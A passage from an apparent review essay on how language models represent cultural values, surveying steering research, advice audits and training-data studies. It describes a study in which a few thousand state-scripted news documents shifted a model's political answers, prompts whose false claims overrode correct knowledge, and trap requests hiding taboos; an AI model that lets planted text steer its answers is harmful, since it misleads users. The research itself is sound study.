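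UniVaR was about 20 percent accurate at identifying which of 127 combinations of model and language had produced a single new question-and-answer pair. Chance would give 0.8 percent, and the best general-purpose text embedding reached 4 percent. UniVaR's accuracy fell to about 2.6 percent on questions unrelated to values, so it was not mainly detecting writing style. It could still be detecting habits that appear only on sensitive questions, such as hedging or refusing.

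UniVaR produces a map in which related cultures tend to be close together. But its training included no answers from people, so the map shows which values models express in each language, not whether speakers of that language hold them.

### Values, or facts that go with them

Arif and colleagues did use people's answers, but their correlations could reflect facts about countries rather than values. Australia and Britain are far apart but share a language, a high income and much of their history. A model that had learned only those facts would place the two countries close together, and controlling for geography would not rule out this explanation. The researchers did not control for wealth or religion, and the work on economic statistics shows that models' internal states can contain detailed information about wealth.

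An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a measure of how much two countries differ in wealth and religion correlates at 0.6 with the model distances (a) and at 0.7 with the survey distances (b). If the model and survey distances correlate at r = 0.52, as they did for Qwen, the correlation left after removing wealth and religion is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) = (0.52 − 0.42) / 0.57 ≈ 0.18

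Religion is hard to remove cleanly because the survey itself measures how important God is to people. A fair test would control for each country's majority religion, but not for how devout its people are. Repeating the comparison without the religious questions would also help.

The situations could also be a source of the correlation. Each country's average came from its own set of situations, written from its Cultural Atlas profile. If two countries' profiles both discuss fasting and alcohol, the model's states for those countries could be similar even if the country names had no effect. All three models were also given the same situations, which could help explain why their distances agreed so well (correlations of 0.70 to 0.86). Using identical situations for every country and changing only the name would rule out this explanation.

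With that fixed, researchers could compare countries with similar wealth, religion and location but different survey answers, or the same country at different times. A country's location and main religion rarely change within a generation, but its views on divorce or homosexuality can. If changing the year in the prompt from 1990 to 2020 moved the model's internal state in the same direction as the survey answers, and by more than economic growth would predict, fixed facts about the country could not explain the shift. Models may do badly on this test. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) reports that four recent models placed countries close to their latest survey positions when the prompt named the country, but represented cultural change over time unreliably.

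### Directions for values

Models also have internal states for values themselves, which researchers can study without naming any country. They collect text that expresses a value and text that doesn't, average the model's states for each, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, v. Adding it to the model's state h while the model writes, a technique called steering, pushes the answers toward that value:

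h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push.

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) found directions for Schwartz's nineteen values and one extra value, then tested whether they formed the circle his theory predicts. If the twenty values are spaced 18 degrees apart, two values k steps apart should have a similarity of cos(18° × k). In a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, the similarities between directions found with the best method had a correlation of 0.51 with this prediction. Larger models in the same family matched the prediction better. Steering toward one value also strengthened compatible values and weakened opposing ones, so the pattern affects what a model does.

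The match fell from 0.51 to 0.33 in the post-trained version of the model. This fits Rozen and colleagues' argument that models could learn the circle in pretraining. But the result depends heavily on how researchers find the directions. Methods that search for whatever change produces the desired answer steered the model toward the chosen value about as well, yet their directions showed almost no trace of the circle. Steering can therefore move a model's answers toward tradition without affecting related values in the way Schwartz's theory predicts.

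*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared the directions for values a model expressed unprompted with those for values it expressed when instructed. The two kinds overlapped, and both worked in other languages even though they were found in English. But the instructed directions also had a distinct component that made models more compliant in general, even in translation tasks. When a model is told to play a traditional person, part of the change in its behavior is therefore a greater readiness to follow instructions, which is unrelated to tradition.

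Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, steered three small models along the two axes of Inglehart and Welzel's map, using dilemmas such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with ones employees choose. Steering a model along one axis also moved it along the other, on average 72 to 81 percent as far. They note that the axes are also correlated across real countries, at 0.474. But if the axes have comparable scales, that correlation would predict only about half as much movement along the second axis as along the first. The models may therefore link secular and self-expression values more strongly than real societies do, much as simulated people hold opinions that are too consistent.

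These directions allow a stronger test of whether models represent countries' values. Researchers could find the direction from independence to obedience using family scenes that mention no country, religion or income. They would then measure how far naming each country moves the model's state along it. If the model represents values, the countries' order along this direction should match their order in the surveys, even among countries with similar wealth and religion. Steering the model along the direction should also change its advice to the daughter from the pharmacy, but not its answers about her country's average income or main religion.

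### Information held but not expressed

In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The researchers measured this gap in seven models using English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Naming the country usually raised the share of locally correct answers by more than 10 percentage points compared with using the local language alone, and larger models had smaller gaps.

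They then tried to close the gap in a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 by steering it along the difference between its internal states with and without a phrase such as "I live in Turkey". The table shows the share of answers that suited the local culture.

| Questions about | No country named | Steered | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.43 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Personal names | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
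| Cultural knowledge, existing test | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Cultural knowledge, AI-written questions | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

A direction found using only personal names worked about as well on the other questions, so it represented more than names. Even an average of the directions for other countries helped somewhat. This average also helped when every option came from a different country, which suggests it didn't simply represent "not American", as it might have when one option was always American.

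Steering never beat naming the country in the prompt, though, which is unsurprising because the steering direction came from prompts that named it. The experiment shows that the model contains information it doesn't use by default, but not that it contains more than a country prompt brings out. Steering did help with stories, which were more varied and, according to an AI judge, less stereotyped than those from prompts that named the country.

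*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended this work using the same story prompts but a different way of finding directions. Its probe scored 53 percent at identifying which of 22 countries a statement was about with the country's name removed, compared with 4.5 percent by chance. When prompts named no country, about 60 percent of Gemma's stories were closest to the model's internal patterns for the United States or the United Kingdom.

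In their comparison, steering worked better than naming the country in the prompt. AI judges found the steered story more faithful to the culture in 48 percent of cases and less faithful in 24 percent, with the rest tied. But the test favoured steering, because the researchers had set its strength for each country at the lowest level that scored better than the prompt. Results also varied by country, with steering winning 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand but 5 for Egypt, the only African country in the study. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), which steered models with directions for languages instead of countries, also found that steering had limits as a complete solution.

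These studies are mostly about facts and story details. Khanuja and colleagues found patterns inside Gemma, including one for tea and one for olives and olive oil that was shared by Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. A model can connect Turkey with olives and tea without representing what Turkish parents expect of a grown daughter.

Arif and colleagues' situations come closer to addressing that question, and they also show a default. Naming the United States changed the models' states less than naming any other country, as if it were already the default. Naming a country improved the advice more when it changed the states more. Even with the country named, the models chose the documented behaviour from two options 76 to 87 percent of the time, but their own written advice matched it only 58 to 75 percent of the time. Guessing accounts for part of that gap, because random guesses would be right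 on about half of the two-option questions.

A false statement in the prompt can also override the correct information a model has about a country's norms. When Arif and colleagues stated the opposite of the real norm, the share of Llama's and Gemma's advice that matched the real one fell below 20 percent. They then blocked the models from reading the false statement while they answered. In situations each model had handled correctly from the country's name alone, this raised the share of correct advice from 25.5 to 88.9 percent for Llama and from 17.6 to 85.7 percent for Gemma. In situations the models had originally got wrong, the share after blocking was 13.9 percent for Llama and 25.8 percent for Gemma, so the models probably had little correct information to recover in most of those cases.

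The models' advice depended heavily on how the prompt presented the false norm. When the prompt credited the norm to a guide to local customs, all three models gave correct advice in less than 8 percent of cases. When the user expressed doubt about the norm, the figure rose to between 43 and 91 percent. If the daughter's uncle told a chatbot that nobody in their country ever refuses their parents, it might well base its advice to her on that claim, even if it had more accurate information about the country.

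## Which norms appear in advice, stories and writing

Most people ask a chatbot for advice or help with an email rather than giving it a questionnaire, and the norms in its replies may differ from the values in its survey answers.

People's answers also differ between questionnaires and concrete situations. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire, then ranked the values that mattered to them in situations such as conflicts over family or work. When they ranked one value above another, the questionnaire predicted that order about 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Priorities also changed with the subject. Participants gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity in choices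 about their own lives, but gave conformity more weight in questions of law and justice. An AI model converted the values participants named into Schwartz's ten, which may have added errors, so the true link between the questionnaire and the rankings could be somewhat stronger.

A decision doesn't reveal the values behind it either. One participant in Singapore and one in China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, the first for the sake of accuracy and the second for public order. Two neighbours could both tell the pharmacist's daughter to take the job abroad, one for the sake of her freedom and the other because she could send money home.

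### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested whether seven models act on the values they state. It used 132 settings, each combining a country and a topic, such as health in Nigeria. In each setting, the model first rated 56 values from Schwartz's theory. For each value, it then chose between two AI-written actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. The table shows how often the rating and the choice disagreed, out of 7,392 pairs, and the researchers' alignment score for two countries.

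| Model | Accepted the value, rejected the action | Rejected the value, chose the action | Mismatches (%) | Score, United States | Score, Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.25 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 802 | 284 | 14.69 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 14.96 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 415 | 729 | 15.48 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 497 | 695 | 16.13 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
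| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 789 | 413 | 16.26 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36 | 1,385 | 19.22 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The scores look much worse than the mismatch rates because of how the researchers calculated them:

score = 2b / (2b + m)

Here b is the number of times the model rejected a value in both tasks, and m is the number of mismatches. The formula ignores the majority of cases, in which the model accepted the value both times. GPT-4o-mini had an average score of 0.56, although its choices matched its stated values about 85 percent of the time.

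Some of the gaps that Shen and colleagues call alarming may come from the test items. Reviewers from the relevant cultures judged 88 percent of a sample of the actions correct, so faulty items could account for many of the mismatches. In one example, a model rejected social power as a workplace value in India, then chose an action in which someone delegates tasks and makes the team keep to deadlines, which many people would call ordinary management.

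All seven models scored lower for the Philippines than for the United States, and several also scored lower across Africa and Asia than in the West. For GPT-4o-mini, the value at stake for the daughter, "choosing own goals", had the widest gap of all in the Philippines but only a small one in the United States. A survey of stated values may therefore predict a model's choices least well in the places where its knowledge is already weakest.

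Models behave differently when they write freely than when they choose between two actions. In their study of everyday situations from 75 countries, Arif and colleagues also gave models prompts that named no country. The models' written advice matched local custom 22 to 26 percentage points more often for English-speaking countries than for others. When the models chose between two options, this gap was at most 11 points, and Gemma matched local custom slightly more often for the other countries. Surveys also rely mostly on fixed options, so they may understate how strongly a model's default values shape its advice.

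Models also fail to apply norms that they can identify when asked directly. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,020 taboos from 77 countries and territories. In China, for example, a green hat is a bad gift for a man because it implies that his wife is unfaithful. The researchers asked models about each taboo directly, then hid it in a harmless-looking request, such as one for help with a gift. In English, GPT-4o-mini answered 76 percent of the direct questions correctly, but 71 percent of its replies to the harmless-looking requests overlooked or endorsed the offensive behaviour. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 71 and 87 percent.

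The researchers kept only requests that worked as traps, so these failure rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. But the contrast with the direct questions is strong evidence that a test of cultural knowledge can overstate how well a model will behave. Training on taboos helped models apply them, but also made models identify taboos where there were none. Models missed more taboos when the culture was close to that of the question's language, which doesn't fit a simple Western lean. Perhaps a familiar setting is less likely to trigger caution.

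The anthropologist Gareth Barkin describes a similar case in an essay republished by Asia Times. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about *malu*, an Indonesian word often translated as "shame". It means an awareness of one's place among others, which someone might feel after speaking out of turn in front of elders. The models mentioned this social side when he asked for a definition, but all three treated *malu* as a private emotion when he used the word in a scenario without asking what it meant. One recommended self-reflection and building confidence. Barkin tested only a handful of concepts, but his examples show that a model can describe a norm when asked and still give advice that ignores it.

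### Advice on family dilemmas

The daughter's problem resembles one in an April 2026 audit of chatbot advice. An eldest child has a career opportunity in another country, but the ageing parents need regular support, the younger siblings can't manage alone, and the community says the eldest has a duty to stay. The parents say they will be fine, but they are visibly struggling. The message ends with a request for advice.

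In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave this and nine other dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts were in English or the main language of one of ten countries, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other AI models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced. The table shows scores averaged across the three chatbots.

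| Country | Local language, no country named | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| Nigeria (English throughout) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
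| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |

Advice to American users, who wrote in English and named no country, averaged 4.23. Only the advice to Indians was close to balanced. Naming the country made the advice less individualist in seven of the nine countries, but it usually remained clearly individualist. This agrees with the surveys, in which naming a country moved models' answers only part of the way.

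Nigeria offers the clearest comparison. When no country was named, the Nigerian and American prompts were identical, and their scores were almost the same (4.17 and 4.23) even though the judges knew which country each user supposedly came from. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the score by 0.4. The chatbots therefore changed their advice, and the judges' own expectations about Nigerians probably explain little of the difference.

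The audit's headline result is less reliable. For each answer, Jeripity Venkata computed

gap = advice score − country's survey score

using a WVS question that was supposed to match the dilemma. Suppose the judges give an answer to the eldest child 4 and 3, for an average of 3.5. Nigeria's survey score for this dilemma is 1.61, so the gap is +1.89, and the advice counts as far too individualist. Germany's is 5.00, so the same advice to a German would have a gap of −1.50.

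The average gap was +0.76. It was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. Claude and GPT-5.4 were 0.02 standard deviations apart, and Gemini was about 0.3 below both. Nigeria had the largest gap (+1.85). Japan had the only negative gap (−0.43), which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded.

But at least two of the survey questions are wrong. The audit uses question 45 for attitudes to divorce, but the catalogue entry for the American data, World Values Survey (2024), lists it as a question about greater respect for authority. The audit uses question 75 for gender roles, but the entry for the German data, World Values Survey (2023), lists it as a question about confidence in universities. These two questions supplied the survey scores for the three dilemmas with the largest gaps, on women's careers, arranged marriage and unhappy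 marriage. Without those three dilemmas, the average gap falls to about +0.35.

The survey scores also seem to be on a different scale from the advice scores. A German score of 5.00 should mean that nearly every German gave the most individualist answer, which is hard to believe. The gaps between the two sets of scores, including the reversal for Japan, therefore can't measure how far the advice is from local opinion.

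The advice scores don't depend on the survey. They give somewhat limited support to the claim that models default to individualist values on family matters, as the surveys also suggest. The two judges agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58), and they might share the chatbots' leanings. The audit also had no human advice for comparison. Some of the dilemmas come from people who plainly want to leave, including a student who feels "suffocated" by a degree their parents chose, and a person in Lagos might also advise that student to leave.

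The chatbots' individualism was also limited to some subjects. They encouraged people to stand up to their parents, but tended to recommend caution and deference when an employee wanted to challenge a manager's bad decision. Their advice therefore doesn't fit a single position on a scale from collectivist to individualist.

### Norms and morals drawn from stories

Stories test whether a model can identify a norm that nobody has pointed out. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) used the plots of 20 films each from China, India, Iran and the United States. People who had lived in each country wrote short rules describing the norms they saw in its films, for example that it is immoral to have an affair while married. GPT-4o also wrote rules for the films, and other people from each country rated all the rules.

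The model's rules were about as accurate as the human ones for three countries and slightly less accurate for China, by 0.2 points out of 5. They were also more generic. A rule that holds almost everywhere will seem accurate in Iran too, so the accuracy ratings are only weak evidence that the model knows much about Iran. Telling the model to answer as someone from the country made no significant difference, perhaps because the plots already revealed the setting.

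Raters found fewer stereotypes in GPT-4o's rules than in the human ones, but stereotypes appeared when the model predicted opinions. Chinese raters moderately agreed that it is bad to work all the time, but when GPT-4o answered as a Chinese person, its most likely response was to disagree. It also predicted that Iranians would strongly agree that young bachelors shouldn't live alone, while real Iranians were divided. Liu and colleagues picked these examples from 338 rules that raters had found stereotypical or that touched on a stereotype, so the examples show that the model can exaggerate but not how often it does.

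When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o's ratings were closest to those it gave when answering as an American and furthest from those it gave when answering as a Chinese person. This is similar to the survey result, but the comparison involved no people. The model's default ratings resemble its own portrayal of an American, which may not match real Americans.

*Lessons Without Borders?* tested interpretation more directly by asking for the moral of a story. Readers of Aesop's fable about the ant and the grasshopper might conclude that hard work is rewarded, or that those who have plenty should share. The researchers took summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries with different languages, and translated each summary into all 14 languages. Three people per language wrote a moral for each story, for a total of 588 morals. Seven models did the same in the role of a native speaker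 from the matching country.

The morals that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave for stories were closer in meaning to individual people's morals than people's morals were to each other. But the models' morals varied much less between languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages. According to AI annotators, the models favoured widely shared values such as security and benevolence, while people were more likely to write morals, such as "Fate always finds you", that expressed none of Schwartz's ten values.

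The researchers interpret the lower variation as a loss of cultural difference, but most of it could be a loss of individual difference. People disagreed about the morals of the stories almost as much within a language as between languages. The average similarity between the morals two people wrote was 0.42 when they used different languages and only 0.011 higher when they used the same one. One model answering in 14 languages is a single respondent, so its answers would vary less than those of many people even if it represented every culture perfectly. A fairer test would measure whether the morals a model writes differ more between languages than within one.

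Readers in all 14 languages preferred morals written by GPT-4o to those written by people, including people from their own country. Among the human morals, they slightly preferred local ones to foreign ones. Quality ratings may therefore reward a model for giving everyone a polished version of the same lesson.

A larger study shows more clearly that models understate differences between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with people's ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. On average, the differences between societies in the models' estimates were less than half as large as those in people's ratings. For many scenarios, the models also predicted poorly which societies would object most, though they did better on kissing and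 flirting. This is direct evidence on the cultural knowledge claim, and it agrees with the compression found in surveys.

### Writing with AI suggestions

A model's defaults can also change what people write. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for leave. About half of them saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals.

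| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy of a program guessing the writer's country, all texts (%) | 90.6 | 83.5 |
| Accuracy of the same kind of program, emails only (%) | 82.9 | 60.0 |

Texts within each country also became more alike, so part of the effect was a general loss of variety. To test whether the suggestions favored one country's style, the researchers compared texts written with suggestions to unaided texts from the other country. The suggestions moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing toward unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Both shifts are small, but they are evidence of a lean toward American style.

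The suggestions had little clear effect on the subjects people chose. Christmas was the favourite festival of 12.5 percent of Indians who wrote without AI and 13.9 percent of those who wrote with it. But the suggestions did change how people described their subjects. An Indian who wrote about Diwali without help mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one who had help wrote about family gatherings, gifts and warmth. Grammar fixes don't explain the change, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries. The emails are the most relevant to social norms, because a request to a boss involves rank and politeness. However, there were only 118 emails, so the sharp drop in accuracy needs confirmation.

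*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) extends this work from short suggestions to complete drafts and also finds a shift in style. It notes that other researchers have confirmed one of the original findings, that Indians accept more suggestions than Americans do. If the daughter used such a tool to tell her parents about the job, her letter might be more direct than one she wrote alone.

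Image models show a similar lean, though most of the evidence concerns customs and objects, which are only loosely tied to values. *Culture in Action* (2025) tested how models pictured social activities in 16 countries and found that every model depicted them more faithfully for the richer countries of the Global North than for the Global South. The gap was small for Qwen-Image, which scored 0.60 for the North and 0.55 for the South. Models did best on activities found everywhere, such as concerts, and worst on local celebrations. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), some participants accepted that a vague prompt needs a default setting but objected to the default always being Western.

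### Learning a new group's norms

All these norms were available in some form during training. People who join a new workplace or family work out its norms from what others do and what they punish, and the theory of appropriateness implies that a model could do the same from examples. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 arbitrary rules that no model could have learned beforehand, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble".

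In each test, two AI agents enforced the rule while discussing difficult exam questions with a newcomer that had to learn it. If the newcomer's message followed the rule, they shared their reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. Otherwise, they replied only "No response." The newcomer, a small version of Gemma 3, rarely learned the rule from a record of its last ten discussions alone, and using Claude Sonnet instead didn't solve the problem. Adding a separate step that looked for a rule and edited the newcomer's messages to follow it helped a lot, but results still varied widely with the type of rule and the model doing the editing.

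The researchers then gave the other agents personal habits that nobody enforced, such as adding a triangle symbol. Systems that followed the real rule better also copied more of these habits. One system correctly included the required symbol when describing the rule, but also listed three irrelevant habits as compulsory.

Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits such as writing a sonnet before answering, which left less room for the answer. A newcomer who understood the rule should have dropped the sonnet, but most systems became worse at both the rule and the exam questions. With the strongest editing model, Gemma 4 31B, scores on both fell by more than half. Young children also copy pointless actions, but earlier experiments found that they do so less when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

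Meaningless rules prevent a model from relying on what it has already learned, but they may make the task harder than real life, where a model could predict that greeting a grandmother matters more than using a triangle. The test is so better evidence about learning from punishment alone than about how a model would perform in an actual family. A chatbot in the daughter's family group chat might pick up that her uncle begins every message with a blessing and that nobody announces a decision before telling her grandmother. It might copy both habits without being able to tell which one the family would be angry with her for forgetting.

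## What comparisons of training data and training stages show about causes

If a chatbot advises the daughter from the pharmacy to take the job abroad, researchers can't tell from the advice alone whether that preference came from pretraining or post-training. To find out, they have to compare models that were trained differently, but most such models differ in several ways at once.

### Amount of text

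If models learn values from text, they should reproduce a society's values better when it has written more text. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* with GPT-4o and the older GPT-4 Turbo. They used 94 World Values Survey (WVS) questions and 21 pairs of a country and a language. They favoured languages spoken mostly in one country, such as Amharic and Burmese, so that the text in each would come mainly from one society. For each pair, the models answered in the language as a citizen of the country. The researchers used each language's share of the world's websites as a stand-in for its share of the training text.

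That share accounted for 44 percent of the variation in accuracy for GPT-4o and 72 percent for GPT-4 Turbo. Error rates were more than five times higher for the languages with the least text than for those with the most.

This correlation could arise even if the models had learned nothing from the extra text. Countries whose languages have few websites tend to be poorer and more religious, so their values are further from the models' default values. A model that gave the same Western answers for every country would make few errors about Germany and many about Ethiopia, so its errors would still rise as the amount of text fell. Models may also misinterpret questions in languages they handle poorly. The people surveyed sometimes answered different questions too, because the Hausa version used a word for terrorism where the English version referred to crime.

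The definition of an error complicates the result further. Kazemi and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it missed the national average by at least half of that average. On a ten-point question about whether divorce can be justified, an answer of 3 is wrong for a country with an average of 2, while any answer from 4 to 10 is right for a country with an average of 7. The rule is therefore harder to satisfy for strict countries on this question. It is easier to satisfy for religious countries on the importance of God, because their averages are high, so it isn't clear which way the rule biases the overall result.

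The web hardly changed between the releases of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, so changes in web text are unlikely to explain the drop from 72 to 44 percent. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had improved the model's performance in languages other than English by using something beyond ordinary web text. But GPT-4o also made more errors than GPT-4 Turbo in languages with a lot of text, especially American English. Those errors would weaken the correlation even if the model had not improved for countries such as Ethiopia.

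*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) asked eight models 1,320 questions in each of 24 languages, such as what values shape family life in a place of the model's choice. The larger a language's share of Common Crawl, the more countries the models mentioned (a rank correlation of 0.84). In Assamese, an official language in India, 83 percent of the places mentioned were in India, while in English only 31 percent were in English-speaking countries. So having little text in a language doesn't always push a model toward Western examples, though naming places in India doesn't show that a model knows what Assamese families value.

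### More languages and larger models

Developers of open models publish some details of their training, so these models can be compared more closely. In *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology*, Kim and Baek (2024) gave several of these models 209 World Values Survey (WVS) questions for 55 countries, naming the country each time. They scored each answer from −1 to 1 and correlated each model's scores with people's average scores across all the questions.

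The models matched Western countries best. Yi, a Chinese model trained on large amounts of English and Chinese, matched non-Western countries much better than the others did. Llama 3 matched Asian countries better than Llama 2 did, and over 5 percent of its training data was high-quality text in more than 30 languages other than English. Kim and Baek conclude that multilingual text improves a model's grasp of other cultures.

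That explanation may be right, but Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion, so the amount of text grew more than sevenfold as the mix changed. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, is also hard to fit into this explanation. It was trained on synthetic text, which Kim and Baek guess larger models wrote, and it outperformed a Llama 3 model twice its size. If they are right, a model can improve without training on more writing by people from other societies.

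Comparing model sizes gives clearer evidence, because all three versions of Llama 2 were trained on the same amount of text. The assistant versions matched people better as size rose from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. A small model's mistakes about a country are therefore weak evidence that its training text lacked the information.

Assistants also matched people better than their base models, which have had only pretraining. Some of this gain may come from skill at multiple-choice questions, which base models often handle badly. A model could also score fairly well on this measure for most countries by giving the world average for every question, because some views, such as disapproval of cheating on taxes, are common almost everywhere.

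Later work makes the link between languages and values look less dependable. Rystrom et al. (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' values more closely. Google's Gemma models did in every language tested, but the OpenAI and OLMo models showed no consistent pattern. Rystrom et al. conclude that getting better at a language isn't enough, and that developers have to work on cultural alignment separately.

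### Chinese and American models

If training text determines values, models made in China should differ from American ones in the way that Chinese people differ from Americans. In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) gave Schwartz's 40-portrait questionnaire to DeepSeek R1, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.0, expecting DeepSeek to put more weight on benevolence and universalism and less on power and achievement.

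Only the second half of this prediction held. All three models ranked benevolence and universalism highest, as most human samples do, and DeepSeek rated them no higher than the others did. DeepSeek rated power and achievement lower than the others did. The estimated effect was −2.08 on a log-odds scale, which cuts the odds of a higher rating to about an eighth (e^−2.08 ≈ 0.12). But the questionnaire has only seven portraits for these two values, and the margin of error runs from almost no difference to a very large one.

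DeepSeek explained its low ratings by writing that an AI has no personal goals or desire to impress anyone. Gemini made a similar point about itself but still chose "a little like me". The difference could therefore come from how each company trained its chatbot to describe itself rather than from Chinese attitudes to ambition. Segerer concedes that the study can't separate these explanations and suggests varying the training data to do so.

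A comparison with survey data goes against the simple prediction. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested Gemma 3 from the United States, Bielik from Poland and a small Qwen3 model from China. The models played 63 kinds of people from the three countries, such as older Polish women with a university education. To compare the answers with people's, the researchers measured how far they would have to move the model's answers along the scale to reproduce the human ones:

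distance = Σ |Fₘ(k) − Fₕ(k)| / (K − 1)

K is the number of options, and F(k) is the share of answers at or below option k, for the model (m) and people (h). A distance of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means the model and the people are at opposite ends of the scale.

No model fitted its home country best. The worst match was between Qwen and the Chinese population, with a distance of 0.436, which is like moving every answer on a four-point question by 1.3 options. Qwen had about a third as many parameters as the other two models, so it might do worse in general, but its size doesn't explain why it did worse on China than on Poland or the United States.

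Chinese and American models differ on politics, but the difference has several possible causes. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that a model's region of origin influences how it rates political figures. The region affects the training text, the languages the developer wants to support, and the rules for moderating answers, and outsiders can't easily separate these. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* adds the law as a cause, since Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Those regulations are unlikely to cover family questions, such as a daughter's choice of job, so these questions would be a better test of what models learn from a society's text.

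### Chinese state media in training text

The clearest experiment on training text concerns politics. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) traced Chinese state-coordinated news from the web into models and then into their answers.

UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* describes a search of CulturaX, a public collection of multilingual training text, for five-word sequences from news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the collection, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent. Only about 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread through reposts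 and ordinary web pages, so a developer who blocked official addresses would miss most of this material.

The researchers then further pretrained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on state-coordinated news. After as few as 6,400 documents, when asked in Chinese about Chinese politics, it gave a more favourable answer than the unmodified model nearly 80 percent of the time. News scripted by the state had a larger effect than either unscripted Chinese news or general Chinese web text, so the change didn't come simply from training on more Chinese text. The change also carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

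Only the added text differed, so this is direct evidence that pretraining text can change the opinions a model expresses. It doesn't show how much of a commercial chatbot's behaviour comes from such text. A few thousand documents may have more influence at the end of training than when scattered among trillions of words, and post-training could weaken or strengthen the effect.

For commercial models, Waight and colleagues had to rely on indirect evidence. Nine people compared answers to the same political questions about China and judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, the figure did not differ from chance. Across 37 countries, models were also more favourable to governments with tight control of the media when asked in the local language than in English. The researchers say in Good Authority's *State media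 control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that none of their studies could prove the claim alone, and that the case rests on all of them together.

This supports the idea that text in a language can shift a model's answers in that language. But the text here is what a government wanted people to read. Chinese writing about parents and children comes from many more people, and its influence on a model could be stronger or weaker.

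### GPT-3 before modern post-training

In 2021 OpenAI's GPT-3 had very little post-training, so its answers were closer to what pretraining alone produces. For *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026), Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues tested it between June and October 2021 and first released their results in 2022. The researchers, who had ties to ten countries, chose laws, speeches and philosophical works with clear values, mostly from their own societies. They had GPT-3 summarise each English text six times and each text in another language ten to twelve times.

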